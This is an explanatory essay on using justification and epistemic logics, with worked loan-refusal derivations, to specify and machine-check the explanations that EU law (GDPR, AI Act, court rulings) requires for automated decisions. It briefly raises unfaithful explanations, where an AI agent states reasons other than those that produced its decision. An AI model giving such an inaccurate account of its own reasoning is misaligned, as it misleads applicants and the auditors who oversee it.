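# Formal logics of justification and whether they can specify what an AI explanation must contain

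## What a specification of an explanation has to settle

Justification logic is a family of formal logics whose formulas include the reason for a claim as well as the claim. The basic formula, t : F, means "t is a justification for F", where F is a statement and t is a symbol whose structure records the steps that make up the reason. Epistemic logic, an older relative, can express "agent i knows that F" but has no symbol for reasons. Related work includes logics of knowing why and formal definitions of causes and sufficient reasons. These began as tools for logicians and philosophers, but they now have a practical use because software decides on loans and telephone contracts, and someone has to write down what an explanation of such a decision must contain. A specification is a written set of conditions that an explanation must meet, precise enough for someone to check.

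Suppose a bank's AI agent, a program that reads application files and decides on them, refuses a loan and sends the applicant one sentence saying that the refusal is due to a default on file. An auditor, a judge or another program now has to check whether that explanation is good enough. The checker could test whether the default exists, whether the bank's rules make a default a ground for refusal, whether the default led the agent to refuse or was added afterwards, and whether the applicant can tell from the sentence what would have to change. An explanation can pass any one of these tests and fail another, so a rule that explanations must be "adequate" does not specify what to check.

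Philosophers of science call the fact or decision to be explained the explanandum, and what someone offers to explain it the explanans. Here the explanandum is the refusal and the explanans is the default. The recipient is the person or agent who gets the explanation. The checker may be someone else, and European law already treats the two differently.

### What European law asks for

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered what such explanations must contain. An Austrian mobile telephone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court that referred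 the case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual profiling had found CK not creditworthy even for 10 euros a month.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people in CK's position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision is fully automated. The Court read this as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision, however complex the system is. The Court added that, for credit profiling, a national court could accept information on how far a change in the data would have changed the result. These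 requirements are meant to let people understand the reasons well enough to give their view of the decision and contest it.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed something much closer to a specification. The company would have to disclose at least the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. It would also supply a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could verify the answer. A program could check a disclosure against these requirements item by item. The Court of Justice did not adopt the proposal, and its own criteria, such as conciseness and intelligibility, leave far more to judgment. But it did insist on an explanation of the procedure actually used, so a clear and correct account of another procedure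 does not count. If the real profiling gave a different result from the one Dun & Bradstreet disclosed, the company has to explain how the real result came about.

The Court also held that a company claiming a trade secret or the privacy of third parties must give the contested information to a supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. The checker may therefore have the whole scoring rule while the recipient has a summary, so whoever writes a specification has to state whether each condition is for the checker or the recipient.

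German courts are still working out what this means for credit scores. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the Federal Court of Justice sent four cases against the credit bureau SCHUFA back to a court in Dresden on 21 October 2026. Under the ruling, if a bank's decision to accept or reject a customer truly depended on the score, SCHUFA must tell that customer how it rated each type of data and how much weight each rating had relative to the others. It cannot refuse by making a general claim of business secrecy. SCHUFA's letters had already given the claimants a risk rating for each data type, but the parties dispute how far each type affects the score. The judges also found two parts of the claimants' requests too vague and want them rewritten.

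*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the EU's right to an explanation "now has content". That is fair, though much of the content so far consists of aims and exclusions.

The EU's AI Act also gives a person whom a decision significantly affects the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system (*Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right extends to decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision.

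It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 today. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the postponed uses. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone, so on paper the right applies now. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so the wording allows a lender to argue that no system has that status before December 2027. It also allows the applicant to reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly. A separate difficulty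 is that the Act will apply to most systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

This dispute may matter little for a loan, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The GDPR already provides it for fully automated refusals. The new Consumer Credit Directive adds a right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data (Article 18(8), as reproduced by Lawplayer). Member States had to apply the directive's measures from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). The GDPR may still change, as Kowalski (2026) wrote in *AI Act* in August that a proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament.

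### Explaining, justifying and knowing why

An applicant who reads the bank's letter knows that the bank refused the loan, but may have no idea why. Knowing that something is true differs from knowing why it is true. A "justification" in justification logic is a reason to believe something, and the letter is an excellent reason to believe that the bank refused. If R stands for the refusal and t for the letter, the formula t : R can therefore be correct without explaining why the bank refused.

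Justifying a decision means showing that it was right by some standard, such as a bank's lending policy, whereas explaining how it came about means identifying what produced it. If a loan officer refuses everyone from one part of town and later finds a default in one applicant's file, the default justifies that refusal under the policy but did not cause it. If a programming error makes a system read a date as a debt and refuse a loan, the error explains the refusal but does not justify it.

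The Court's phrase "actually applied" requires explanation in this sense. Someone who wants to contest a decision will usually want the justification as well, because their complaint may be that the bank correctly followed an unlawful procedure. A specification can require both, but if it doesn't distinguish them, the loan officer's letter about the default will satisfy it.

### The loan case

A small example is enough to show most of the difficulties. An agent decides on loans by looking at three facts: D, there is a default on file; I, the applicant has enough income; G, the applicant has a guarantor. R stands for refusal. The rule is

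R ↔ D ∨ (¬I ∧ ¬G)

The symbols are the standard logical connectives. ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or" (at least one of the two). F → G, "if F then G", is false only when F is true and G is false. F ↔ G is true when F and G are both true or both false. So the agent refuses exactly when there is a default or there is neither enough income nor a guarantor.

| Default (D) | Enough income (I) | Guarantor (G) | Outcome |
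|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | yes or no | refused |
| no | yes | yes or no | granted |
| no | no | yes | granted |
| no | no | no | refused |

The applicant has a default, too little income and no guarantor, so D is true and I and G are false. The default alone is enough for refusal, and so is the combination of too little income and no guarantor.

This is a problem for the form of explanation the Court suggested, which describes how far a change in the data would have changed the result. If the default is cleared, the agent still refuses because the applicant has neither enough income nor a guarantor. If the applicant gains enough income or a guarantor, the agent still refuses because of the default. A letter reporting that no single change would alter the result would be true but useless. The smallest changes that lead to a loan involve two facts, since the default must be cleared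 and the applicant must also have either enough income or a guarantor. Such a case is not unusual, because people who have defaulted may well be short of income too.

Logic can show that each ground suffices. A formula is valid if it is true whatever truth values its letters have, as D ∨ ¬D is. The lending rule is not valid, because another bank could have a different rule, but R follows from the rule together with D, since every assignment of truth values that makes both true also makes R true. R likewise follows from the rule together with ¬I ∧ ¬G. Both arguments for R are good, but that does not settle which one the agent followed.

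### What "knows that" leaves out

Epistemic logic, to which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave its classic form in 1962, interprets knowledge through possible worlds. A world is one complete way that things might be. In the loan case, eight worlds cover every combination of D, I and G, with R fixed by the rule, and R is true in five of them. For each agent i, a relation ~ᵢ links the worlds that i cannot tell apart on the information available. The formula K_i F, "i knows that F", then has an exact condition:

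K_i F is true at world w if and only if F is true at every world v such that w ~ᵢ v.

In other words, i knows that F when F holds in every situation that i cannot rule out. A formula with K_i in it is valid if it is true at every world of every such model. The standard system, S5, takes ~ᵢ to be an equivalence relation: every world links to itself, links run in both directions, and two links in a row make a link. Beyond the ordinary laws of the connectives, it has these principles:

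- K_i(F → G) → (K_i F → K_i G): the agent knows whatever follows from what it knows.
- K_i F → F: knowledge is factive, meaning that it guarantees the truth of what the agent knows.
- K_i F → K_i K_i F: an agent that knows something knows that it knows it.
- ¬K_i F → K_i ¬K_i F: an agent that does not know something knows that it does not.
- If F is valid, then K_i F is valid too.

No person reasons this well, and logicians treat S5 as an idealisation. It has a more serious shortcoming for explanations, as an example with three bank clerks shows. All three know the lending rule. The first has seen only the outcome and cannot rule out any of the five refusal worlds. The second has seen only the default, which leaves four worlds. The third has seen the missing income and guarantor but not the credit register, which leaves two. K_i R is true of all three, but if they were asked why the bank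 refused, they would give different answers or none.

Other formulas do distinguish the clerks. K_i D, for example, is true only of the one who saw the default. But suppose two programs both have the complete file. The first looks up defaults and stops when it finds one, while the second looks at income and guarantor and stops there. Each has ruled out every world but the actual one, so the same formulas K_i F are true of both. Yet "It refused because of the default" is correct only for the first. K_i F specifies an agent and a fact, but not how the agent got from the evidence to the conclusion.

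One might try to build the reason from the parts at hand, and say that D is i's reason for R when i knows D and knows that D → R:

K_i D ∧ K_i(D → R)

This definition admits far too much. Let T be the statement that the application arrived on a Tuesday. The formula R → (T → R) is valid, because a conditional with a true second part is true. By the last of the S5 principles, i knows this formula, and by the first, K_i R → K_i(T → R) follows. So anyone who knows about the refusal also knows that if the application arrived on a Tuesday, the bank refused it. If the applicant remembers that it did arrive on a Tuesday, the day of the week counts as a reason for the refusal under the definition.

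A stricter requirement is that the conditional hold in every world that obeys the lending rule, including those that i has already ruled out. This excludes Tuesday as a ground, since the bank grants some loans on Tuesdays. But both real grounds still meet the requirement, and the two programs remain indistinguishable.

### The questions in order

Turning the legal texts into something a machine can check takes an intermediate step. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) proposes comparing the properties the law requires of an explanation with the properties technical methods provide. A legal expert on the team sorted the Act's requirements by, among other things, whom they address and what must be explained. A logical specification has to define such properties exactly, which requires answering six questions, each of which depends to some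 extent on the earlier answers.

1. What form does a reason take? The bank's sentence about the default is free prose. Justification logic puts a justification term in its place, with a structure that shows which facts and rules went in.
2. How does someone check it? Given a structured reason, a program can test whether it supports R under the lending rule without trusting the agent that supplied it.
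3. What makes a reason explanatory? The refusal letter supports R, and so does an entry in the bank's database that reads "refused". A specification needs a condition that excludes both.
4. Which facts must the explanation name? It could name the default, the missing income and guarantor, or both grounds, and "cause" and "enough to guarantee the outcome" are different standards for choosing.
5. What must the recipient come to know? K_i R is too little. Logics of knowing why add an operator, Ky_i, for what is missing, but the right content also varies with the person who asked and, where several agents contributed, with which of them owes the explanation.
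6. Is the explanation faithful, that is, are the stated reasons the ones that produced the output? For the two programs with the same file, no inspection of the sentence can settle this. Someone has to test the program, and the problem is harder when the agent is a language model that writes its reasons in fluent prose.

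## Writing an agent's reason as a formula

Epistemic logic cannot distinguish two programs that refuse the same loan on different grounds, because K_i R has no term for the ground. In justification logic, the term t in t : F represents the ground.

### Terms and formulas

The simplest terms are variables and constants. A variable (x, y, z) stands for a reason from outside the logic, such as a document or an observation. A constant (usually c) stands for a reason to accept a basic truth without further argument. Three operations build longer terms from terms s and t: s·t (application), s+t (sum) and !t (verification). Any term t and formula F form a new formula, t : F. Since F may itself contain a term, s : (t : F) is also a formula, and it means that s is a reason to believe that t is a reason for F.

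None of this defines what a justification is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011), the logic treats t : F much as ordinary logic treats "or": it lays down laws for the symbol and leaves the analysis to others. These are the main laws:

- Application: s : (F → H) → (t : F → [s·t] : H). If s is a reason for "if F then H" and t is a reason for F, then s·t is a reason for H.
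- Sum: s : F → [s+t] : F, and t : F → [s+t] : F. Whatever either term supports, the sum supports too.
- Factivity: t : F → F. If there is a reason of this kind for F, then F is true.
- Positive introspection: t : F → !t : (t : F). If t is a reason for F, then !t is a reason to believe that it is.

The application law adds explicit reasons to the epistemic principle K_i(F → H) → (K_i F → K_i H). The encyclopedia's examples of !t are a referee's report that certifies a proof and the output of a program that checked one. An auditor's certificate that the bank's letter supports the refusal would be another example.

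Justification logics differ in which of the four laws they include. The basic one, J, adds application and sum to ordinary propositional logic. JT adds factivity to J, and the Logic of Proofs (LP) adds positive introspection to JT.

These laws alone do not prove any formula of the form t : F. The agent they describe is a complete sceptic who can reason only conditionally, concluding that if x is a reason for one formula and y for another, then a certain term is a reason for a third. A constant specification makes the agent less sceptical. It is a list of formulas c : F in which F is an axiom of the logic, and it can also contain formulas such as c₂ : (c₁ : F), which give a reason for accepting an item already on the list. The list may be empty or finite, or it may cover every axiom, including those that the list itself adds. If it covers every axiom, a theorem called internalization says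 that whenever the logic proves F, it also proves t : F for some term t built by following the steps of the proof.

The list determines which logical steps the recipient of an explanation must accept without argument, so a shorter list makes explanations longer. The lending rule does not belong on the list because it is a fact about one bank, not an axiom of logic. It must be a premise with its own term.

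### Two derivations of one refusal

In the loan case the applicant has a default on file (D), too little income (¬I) and no guarantor (¬G). Let a stand for the clause of the bank's lending policy that deals with defaults, and d for the entry in the credit register. The premises are a : (D → R) and d : D. The derivation is short:

1. a : (D → R) (premise)
2. d : D (premise)
3. a : (D → R) → (d : D → [a·d] : R) (application law)
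4. d : D → [a·d] : R (from 1 and 3)
5. [a·d] : R (from 2 and 4)

The other ground takes one more ingredient. Let b stand for the policy's clause on income and guarantors, p for the applicant's payslips and g for the blank guarantor field on the form. The premises are b : ((¬I ∧ ¬G) → R), p : ¬I and g : ¬G. The two facts about the applicant arrive separately, while the clause needs them joined by "and". A constant c does the joining, as a reason for the logical truth ¬I → (¬G → (¬I ∧ ¬G)). Using the application law at each step gives:

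1. [c·p] : (¬G → (¬I ∧ ¬G))
2. [[c·p]·g] : (¬I ∧ ¬G)
3. [b·[[c·p]·g]] : R

If we write n for [[c·p]·g], the last line becomes [b·n] : R. The terms [a·d] and [b·n] support the same claim, but an auditor can see from each term which clause and which documents it uses.

Terms also help with the puzzle about Tuesday. The argument that let the day of the week count as a reason for the refusal also works here. If z is the date stamp, so that z : T, and c′ is a constant for R → (T → R), then [[c′·[a·d]]·z] : R follows. But the term contains [a·d], which is already a reason for R on its own, so a reader can see from the term that the date stamp contributes nothing.

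The sum law also hides which ground the bank relied on. The formula [[a·d]+[b·n]] : R follows from [a·d] : R, and it also follows from [b·n] : R, so a bank that offers the sum has not committed itself to either ground. Nor has it committed itself to both terms being reasons, because [a·d] : R also yields [[a·d]+z] : R, where z is the date stamp. The encyclopedia compares s+t to a set of two volumes, at least one of which contains the proof. That is enough for a mathematician who only wants to know that a proof exists, but it tells an applicant only that the reason is somewhere in the file.

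A specification can prevent this by rejecting terms that contain +. Nothing in the rest of the logic depends on the operation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two systems, J⁻ and JNoC⁻, that do without it. (Logics of knowing why have their own grounds for dropping it.)

However, banning sums doesn't settle which reason the agent used, because t : F means only that t is *a* reason for F. The two programs with the complete file have the premises of both derivations. If the explanation must give the reason a program followed, the program has to record the term as it runs, and someone has to test whether the record is true.

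### What the Logic of Proofs was for

The laws come from LP, which the logician Sergei Artemov introduced in 1995 to solve a problem about mathematical proof. In intuitionistic logic, which goes back to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, a statement counts as true only if it has a proof. Logicians had an informal account of what this meant for each connective (for instance, a proof of "F and H" consists of a proof of F and a proof of H), but not an exact one.

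Kurt Gödel took a first step in 1933 by translating intuitionistic logic into the modal logic S4, reading □F as "F is provable". S4 has the same laws as the epistemic logic S5, except for the principle that if one does not know something, one knows that one does not know it. But □ cannot mean provability in a fixed formal theory such as Peano arithmetic. The formula □(□F → F) is a theorem of S4, and if F is a contradiction, it would mean that the theory proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. In a lecture in Vienna in 1938, Gödel observed that formulas of the form "t is a proof of F" could help, but the lecture was not published until 1995. By then Artemov had independently found such a logic and connected it both to S4 and to ordinary proofs. In his logic, LP, s·t corresponds to one step of inference from two proofs, and s+t to writing one proof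 after another.

The realization theorem links S4 to LP. It states that an algorithm can turn any theorem of S4 into a theorem of LP by replacing each □ with a term. For example, the law □F → □□F becomes x : F → !x : (x : F). The algorithm assigns variables to the boxes on the "if" side as inputs and works out the remaining terms from them. Every general law about knowing therefore has a counterpart about reasons, in which one can compute a reason for the conclusion from reasons for the premises. In *The logic of justification*, Artemov (2016) states a general version that covers epistemic modal logics as a family.

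The theorem covers only laws, and "this clerk knows that the bank refused the loan" is not one. No algorithm can recover the clerk's reason from K_i R. In the opposite direction, erasing the terms from [a·d] : R and [b·n] : R leaves the same formula, □R, so the information that distinguishes the two grounds is lost.

The full S5 of the previous section also has a counterpart, but it requires a stranger operation. The principle ¬K_i F → K_i ¬K_i F becomes ¬(t : F) → ?t : ¬(t : F), where ?t is a reason to believe that t is *not* a reason for F. No such operation exists for mathematical proofs, since ?t would have to be a single proof of infinitely many statements, one for each F that t fails to prove. An auditor can certify that a letter does not support a refusal, but only by looking at the two together.

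### A good and a bad route to one belief

The best-known example in the field comes from the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke. Someone drives through a district full of papier-mâché barns without knowing that they are there, looks at a real barn and believes that it is a barn. Most people would say that the driver does not know this, since a fake would have looked the same. If the barn is red and none of the fakes are, the driver can know that it is a red barn. The driver then seems to know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn, even though the second follows from the first.

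Let B mean "the object is a barn" and C "the object is red". Epistemic logic has only one formula for knowing that the object is a barn, K_i B. This formula follows from K_i(B ∧ C) and K_i((B ∧ C) → B), but in the story the driver appears not to know that the object is a barn. Justification logic has several formulas for this. Here t : F means that the driver believes F for reason t. Let u be the driver's impression of a barn, v the impression of a red barn, and q a reason for the logical truth (B ∧ C) → B.

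1. u : B (premise)
2. v : (B ∧ C) (premise)
3. q : ((B ∧ C) → B) (premise)
4. [q·v] : B (from 2 and 3 by the application law)

Lines 1 and 4 give different reasons for the same claim. The driver knows that there is a barn for the reason q·v, and merely believes it for the reason u. The two verdicts no longer contradict each other, and the driver's knowledge still extends to what follows from it.

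The formulas u : B and [q·v] : B have the same form, so the derivation does not show which of the two reasons is the good one. We know that v yields knowledge and u does not only from the story about the fakes. The same problem arises when a bank searches a credit register. A search by surname may find a default that does belong to the applicant, but it would also have found a namesake's. A search by surname and date of birth is much safer. Because the two searches have different terms, an auditor can ask which one the agent relied on, but needs outside information about surnames to judge the answer.

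### Who decides what counts as evidence

Laws alone do not settle when a formula such as d : D is true. The usual answer comes from the logician Melvin Fitting, who in 2005 combined the possible worlds of epistemic logic with a device by Alexey Mkrtychev called an evidence function. The function, written E, takes a term and a formula and returns a set of worlds: E(t, F) contains the worlds in which t is admissible evidence for F. The formula t : F is then true at world w if and only if

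1. F is true at every world that the agent cannot rule out at w, and
2. w belongs to E(t, F).

The first condition is the same as for K_i F, and the second is new. An agent can therefore fail to believe F for a given reason either because the agent does not believe F or because the reason is not admissible for F. "Admissible" is used in the legal sense, in which a document may be worth the jury's attention without proving anything.

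The evidence function has to respect the operations:

- E(s, F → H) ∩ E(t, F) ⊆ E(s·t, H). Where s is evidence for the conditional and t for its first part, s·t is evidence for its second part.
- E(s, F) ∪ E(t, F) ⊆ E(s+t, F). Where either term is evidence for F, so is the sum.
- If c : F is in the constant specification, then E(c, F) contains every world.

Factivity adds only the requirement that agents never rule out the actual world. The operator ! adds further conditions, the most important being that !t is evidence for t : F wherever t is evidence for F.

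Beyond such conditions, the modeller is free to choose E. Suppose a bank sets E(z, R) to contain every world, thereby declaring the date stamp admissible evidence for refusals. Then z : R is true in any world where the agent knows that the loan was a refusal. No theorem rules this out, because by the completeness theorem for these models, the logic proves exactly the formulas that hold under every permitted evidence function, including absurd ones. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* even uses an absurd function to make a technical point, in a model with a single world where every term is evidence for every formula, with one exception.

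A less obvious mistake is to write a single evidence function for the whole office. This gives the wrong result for the clerk who has seen only the outcome of the application. The policy clause a is evidence for D → R, and the register entry d is evidence for D, so by the condition on application, a·d is evidence for R. The clerk also knows R, so both conditions hold and [a·d] : R is true of this clerk, who has never seen the register. Yet d : D is false of the same clerk, who cannot rule out that there was no default. To avoid giving people reasons they never had, the modeller must write a separate function for each clerk and admit only the documents that the clerk has seen.

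Even that is not enough for the two programs with the complete file. The modeller can make the formulas differ as they should by making a·d admissible for one program and b·n for the other, but this requires knowing beforehand how each program reached its decision. A specification in this style needs its evidence function written out as a table of which documents count as evidence for which facts. Lawyers and credit officers will have more to contribute to that table than logicians.

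### Reasons that may be false and reasons that guarantee truth

The writer of a specification also has to choose which laws to adopt, and the main choice is whether to include factivity. The faulty system in Section 1 reads a date as a debt. If no default is on file, D is false, but the system still treated its misreading as a reason for D. In J, which lacks factivity, an auditor can write d : D and [a·d] : R to describe how the system reasoned. In JT, d : D would imply D, so the auditor would have to say that the system had no reason for D. J is therefore better for recording what an agent relied on. JT suits a specification that lets the bank give reasons only for claims that are true, and the checker must then confirm D before accepting d : D.

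A reason can be factive without being a good reason. The philosopher Bertrand Russell described a man who believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B. The belief is true, because the late Prime Minister was Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, but the man holds it because he thinks the Prime Minister was Balfour. Let L be the belief, r a good reason for it and w the man's bad one. The premises are w : L, r : L and r : L → L. The last two imply L. Since a conditional with a true second part is true, w : L → L follows as well, so the good reason makes the bad one factive.

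The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this induced factivity and gives a test for it, which is to delete r : L from the premises and check whether w : L → L still follows. It does not, as the odd single-world model proves. The test matters more for refusals than for most claims, because nobody disputes that the bank refused. R is true, so t : R → R is true for every term t, including the date stamp. Requiring the bank's reason to be factive *for the refusal* therefore excludes nothing. The requirement matters only when it applies to the parts of the term, such as d : D and p : ¬I.

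### Reasons that later facts can defeat

The laws treat reasons like mathematical proofs, which remain valid whatever is learned later. If t : F holds, then [t+u] : F holds for any u, so further evidence cannot defeat a reason. Pandžić (2022), in *A logic of defeasible argumentation*, objects that almost no reasons outside mathematics are like this, and that Fitting's models take admissibility as given without describing how one reason defeats another.

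Pandžić adapts an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which a table looks red. If you learn that the room has red lighting, you lose your reason to think the table is red but gain no reason to think it isn't, which is an undercut. If you learn instead that the table was white when it left the factory, you gain a reason for the opposite conclusion, which is a rebuttal. In the loan case, news that the default is a clerical error is an undercut, while news that a state scheme obliges the bank to lend to this applicant would be a rebuttal.

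Pandžić's logic for such cases starts from facts in JT, so its starting points are factive, and adds default rules, which hold unless something counts against them. Under a default rule, if t is a reason for F and nothing in the agent's information contradicts [u·t] : H, then the agent may adopt [u·t] : H. Each default rule is based on a conditional, u : (F → H), which Pandžić calls its warrant. An undercut is a reason to deny the warrant.

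The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2021), to which Pandžić contributed a chapter, includes a worked example. Petersen is Swedish, which is a reason to think that Petersen is not a Roman Catholic. Learning that Petersen's parents emigrated from Austria undercuts the step from "Swedish" to "not Catholic" without casting doubt on Petersen's being Swedish. Petersen's visit to a Catholic cathedral at Christmas is a separate reason to think that Petersen is Catholic.

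The clerical error fits the same pattern. Suppose the applicant complains and the agent reconsiders the application, so that R is now a verdict it can still change. The credit register has sent a correction notice, e, which is a reason for M: "the default on file is a clerical error". The entry itself is still on file, so d : D remains a fact. The facts are d : D, p : ¬I, g : ¬G and e : M, and n : (¬I ∧ ¬G) follows from them as before. A bank policy k makes erroneous entries a ground for setting aside the clause on defaults. There are three default rules:

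| Default rule | If the agent has | it may adopt |
|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | d : D | [a·d] : R |
| δ₂ | e : M | [k·e] : ¬(a : (D → R)) |
| δ₃ | n : (¬I ∧ ¬G) | [b·n] : R |

All three apply, and the agent collects their conclusions before deciding which to keep. The conclusion of δ₂ denies a : (D → R), which is the warrant of δ₁. This undercuts the reason [a·d], so the agent must drop it. Nothing attacks [k·e] or [b·n]. The agent is left with the original facts, the denial of the warrant and [b·n] : R. It still refuses the loan, but it may no longer give the default as its reason. Epistemic logic would not capture this change, because K_i R holds before and after.

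If the applicant had earned enough, the agent would have had no reason to refuse, but it would not have gained a reason to grant the loan, just as red lighting does not show that a table is white. If the state scheme gives a reason for ¬R, that reason instead rebuts the reason for R. Whichever default rule the agent applies first then blocks the other, because by factivity one yields R and the other ¬R.

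For this to work, the clauses of the lending policy had to change from premises to default rules. In the earlier derivations, a : (D → R) was a premise. If it were still one, δ₂ could never apply, because factivity rules out a reason for the denial of an established fact. A correction notice can therefore override only what the writer enters as a default rule, not what the writer enters as a fact. The method also cannot remove a fact. If the register deletes the entry altogether, D becomes false and d : D must be removed from the list, which requires a further operation from the logic of belief revision.

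The erroneous entry still explains the first refusal, so a bank that withdrew [a·d] from its account of why it originally refused would be falsifying the record. The correction notice removes the justification for the refusal. A language with only one colon cannot express the difference between explaining the refusal and justifying it.

Letia and Groza (2013), in *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents*, propose a logic that keeps t : F for "t justifies F" and adds t ◁ F for "t explains F". Their example is a firm that delivers late because its supplier was late. The supplier's lateness explains the delay to the customer but may not justify it, because the supplier may never have committed itself to delivering the parts, or the firm may have failed to pay for them on time. When someone combines reasons by application and one of them only explains, the result only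 explains too. So if a ◁ (D → R) records how the bank's program works, and d : D holds, then [a·d] ◁ R follows but [a·d] : R does not. After the correction notice, the bank should describe its first refusal in this way, as explained but not justified.

The details of Letia and Groza's logic are less convincing. They keep the sum law for justifications but omit it for explanations, so that new information can overturn an explanation. Omitting the law does not make this possible. If t ◁ F follows from the premises, it still follows after someone adds more, and withdrawing it requires a mechanism like Pandžić's default rules. They intend another axiom, F → (t : F ∨ t ◁ F), to mean that every truth has some justification or explanation. But if it holds for every term t, as their other axioms do, then the date stamp justifies or explains every truth. These problems don't affect the idea of using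 two symbols, which a specification could adopt without the axioms.

Sometimes the dispute is over the facts. The register may report a default while the applicant's bank statements show every payment on time. In JT the two records cannot both be reasons, since D and ¬D cannot both be true, and in J a single agent that accepted both would believe a contradiction. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same difficulty in autonomous cars. One car needs to change lanes to get around an obstacle while another approaches from behind. The first car's radar indicates that the other car is fast, but its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, indicates that it is slow.

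They solve this by sorting the evidence into groups. Each source, such as a sensor, a rule or a goal, is an indivisible unit, and a justification graph shows which units the car may combine. Every permitted combination has to be consistent, so the radar and lidar readings go into different combinations. The car then looks for a plan that works under all of them. If its goal is only to stay in its lane until the other car has passed, it can find such a plan despite the contradiction. If its goal is to pull out first in case the other car is slow, it needs more information, which it could get, for instance, by asking the other car for its speed and trusting the answer over its own sensors.

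Damm and colleagues dropped the sum law because they could not find a meaningful example that used it. They also dropped the order of application, so the reason for a conclusion is a set of sources, such as {a, d}, with no record of how they fit together. But under one of their axioms, if a group of sources supports a conclusion, so does every larger group that contains it. This has much the same effect as the sum law, since {a, d} still supports the conclusion when the date stamp is added. They remove such unneeded sources afterwards with a solver, a program that searches for contradictions. The solver combines the available information with the denial of the conclusion and extracts a smallest part that is already contradictory. The sources in that part are the justification. The refusal has two such sets, {a, d} and {b, p, g}, and the method does not rank one above the other.

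The car resolves a contradiction by accepting or rejecting each source as a whole, so the result depends on what counts as one source. If a bank treated the entire credit register as one source, a single default recorded by clerical error would force it to reject every entry or none. If it treated each entry as a separate source, it could reject the erroneous default and keep the rest.

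## Checking a written reason by machine

An auditor who receives the formula [b·n] : R from the bank can check it with a program. The amount of computation needed depends on how much the bank sends, which might be the whole derivation, only the term, or only an assurance that some reason for the refusal exists.

### How much the bank has to send

If the bank sends the whole derivation, the program checks it line by line. Each line must be a premise, an axiom, an item in the constant specification, or a formula H that follows from two earlier lines, F and F → H. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales calls a proof formal when it has been checked in this way down to the basic rules of logic. The check usually requires a computer because there are so many steps, but the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the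 derivation's length. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and usually consider such tasks feasible.

A term leaves out the formulas between the premises and the conclusion, so the program has to reconstruct them. Take [b·[[c·p]·g]], the term for the ground about income and guarantors. The program has a list of what each document supports. The constant c stands for a pattern, X → (Y → (X ∧ Y)), in which X and Y can be any formulas. The program works from the inside out:

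1. In c·p, the payslips p support ¬I, so X must be ¬I. The result supports Y → (¬I ∧ Y).
2. In [c·p]·g, the blank field g supports ¬G, so Y must be ¬G. The result supports ¬I ∧ ¬G.
3. This is what the policy clause b requires, so the whole term supports R.

If the bank had sent [a·g] instead, the program would have stopped at once, because the clause on defaults needs D and g supplies ¬G. *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2014) shows that this kind of matching can rebuild a proof in polynomial time from any valid formula t : F of the Logic of Proofs, provided that t contains no sums and each constant stands for only one axiom pattern. The same method works for the loan's premises as long as each document supports only one formula.

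Sums make the task harder. The term [s₁+s₂]·[t₁+t₂] could support a conclusion in four ways, and a term with twenty such either-or choices could do so in over a million. Nikolai Krupski proved in 2006 that whenever a term supports a formula, there is a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Problems with this property form the class NP. Samuel Buss and Roman Kuznets proved in 2012 that, under reasonable restrictions on the constant specification, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. A second reason to ban sums in a specification is therefore that a program can check terms without them quickly. If the specification allows sums, it can require the bank to mark which half of each one is used to reach the conclusion.

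If the bank sends no term, the program has to find out whether one exists. When the premises and conclusion are not about reasons themselves, as in the loan case, and the constant specification covers every axiom, a suitable term exists exactly when the conclusion follows by ordinary propositional logic. The program can check this with a table of every combination of truth values for D, I, G and R, which has sixteen rows and doubles in size with each further fact. One row in which the premises are true and the conclusion false is enough for a "no", which places the problem in the class co-NP, but no known method guarantees a short proof of every "yes".

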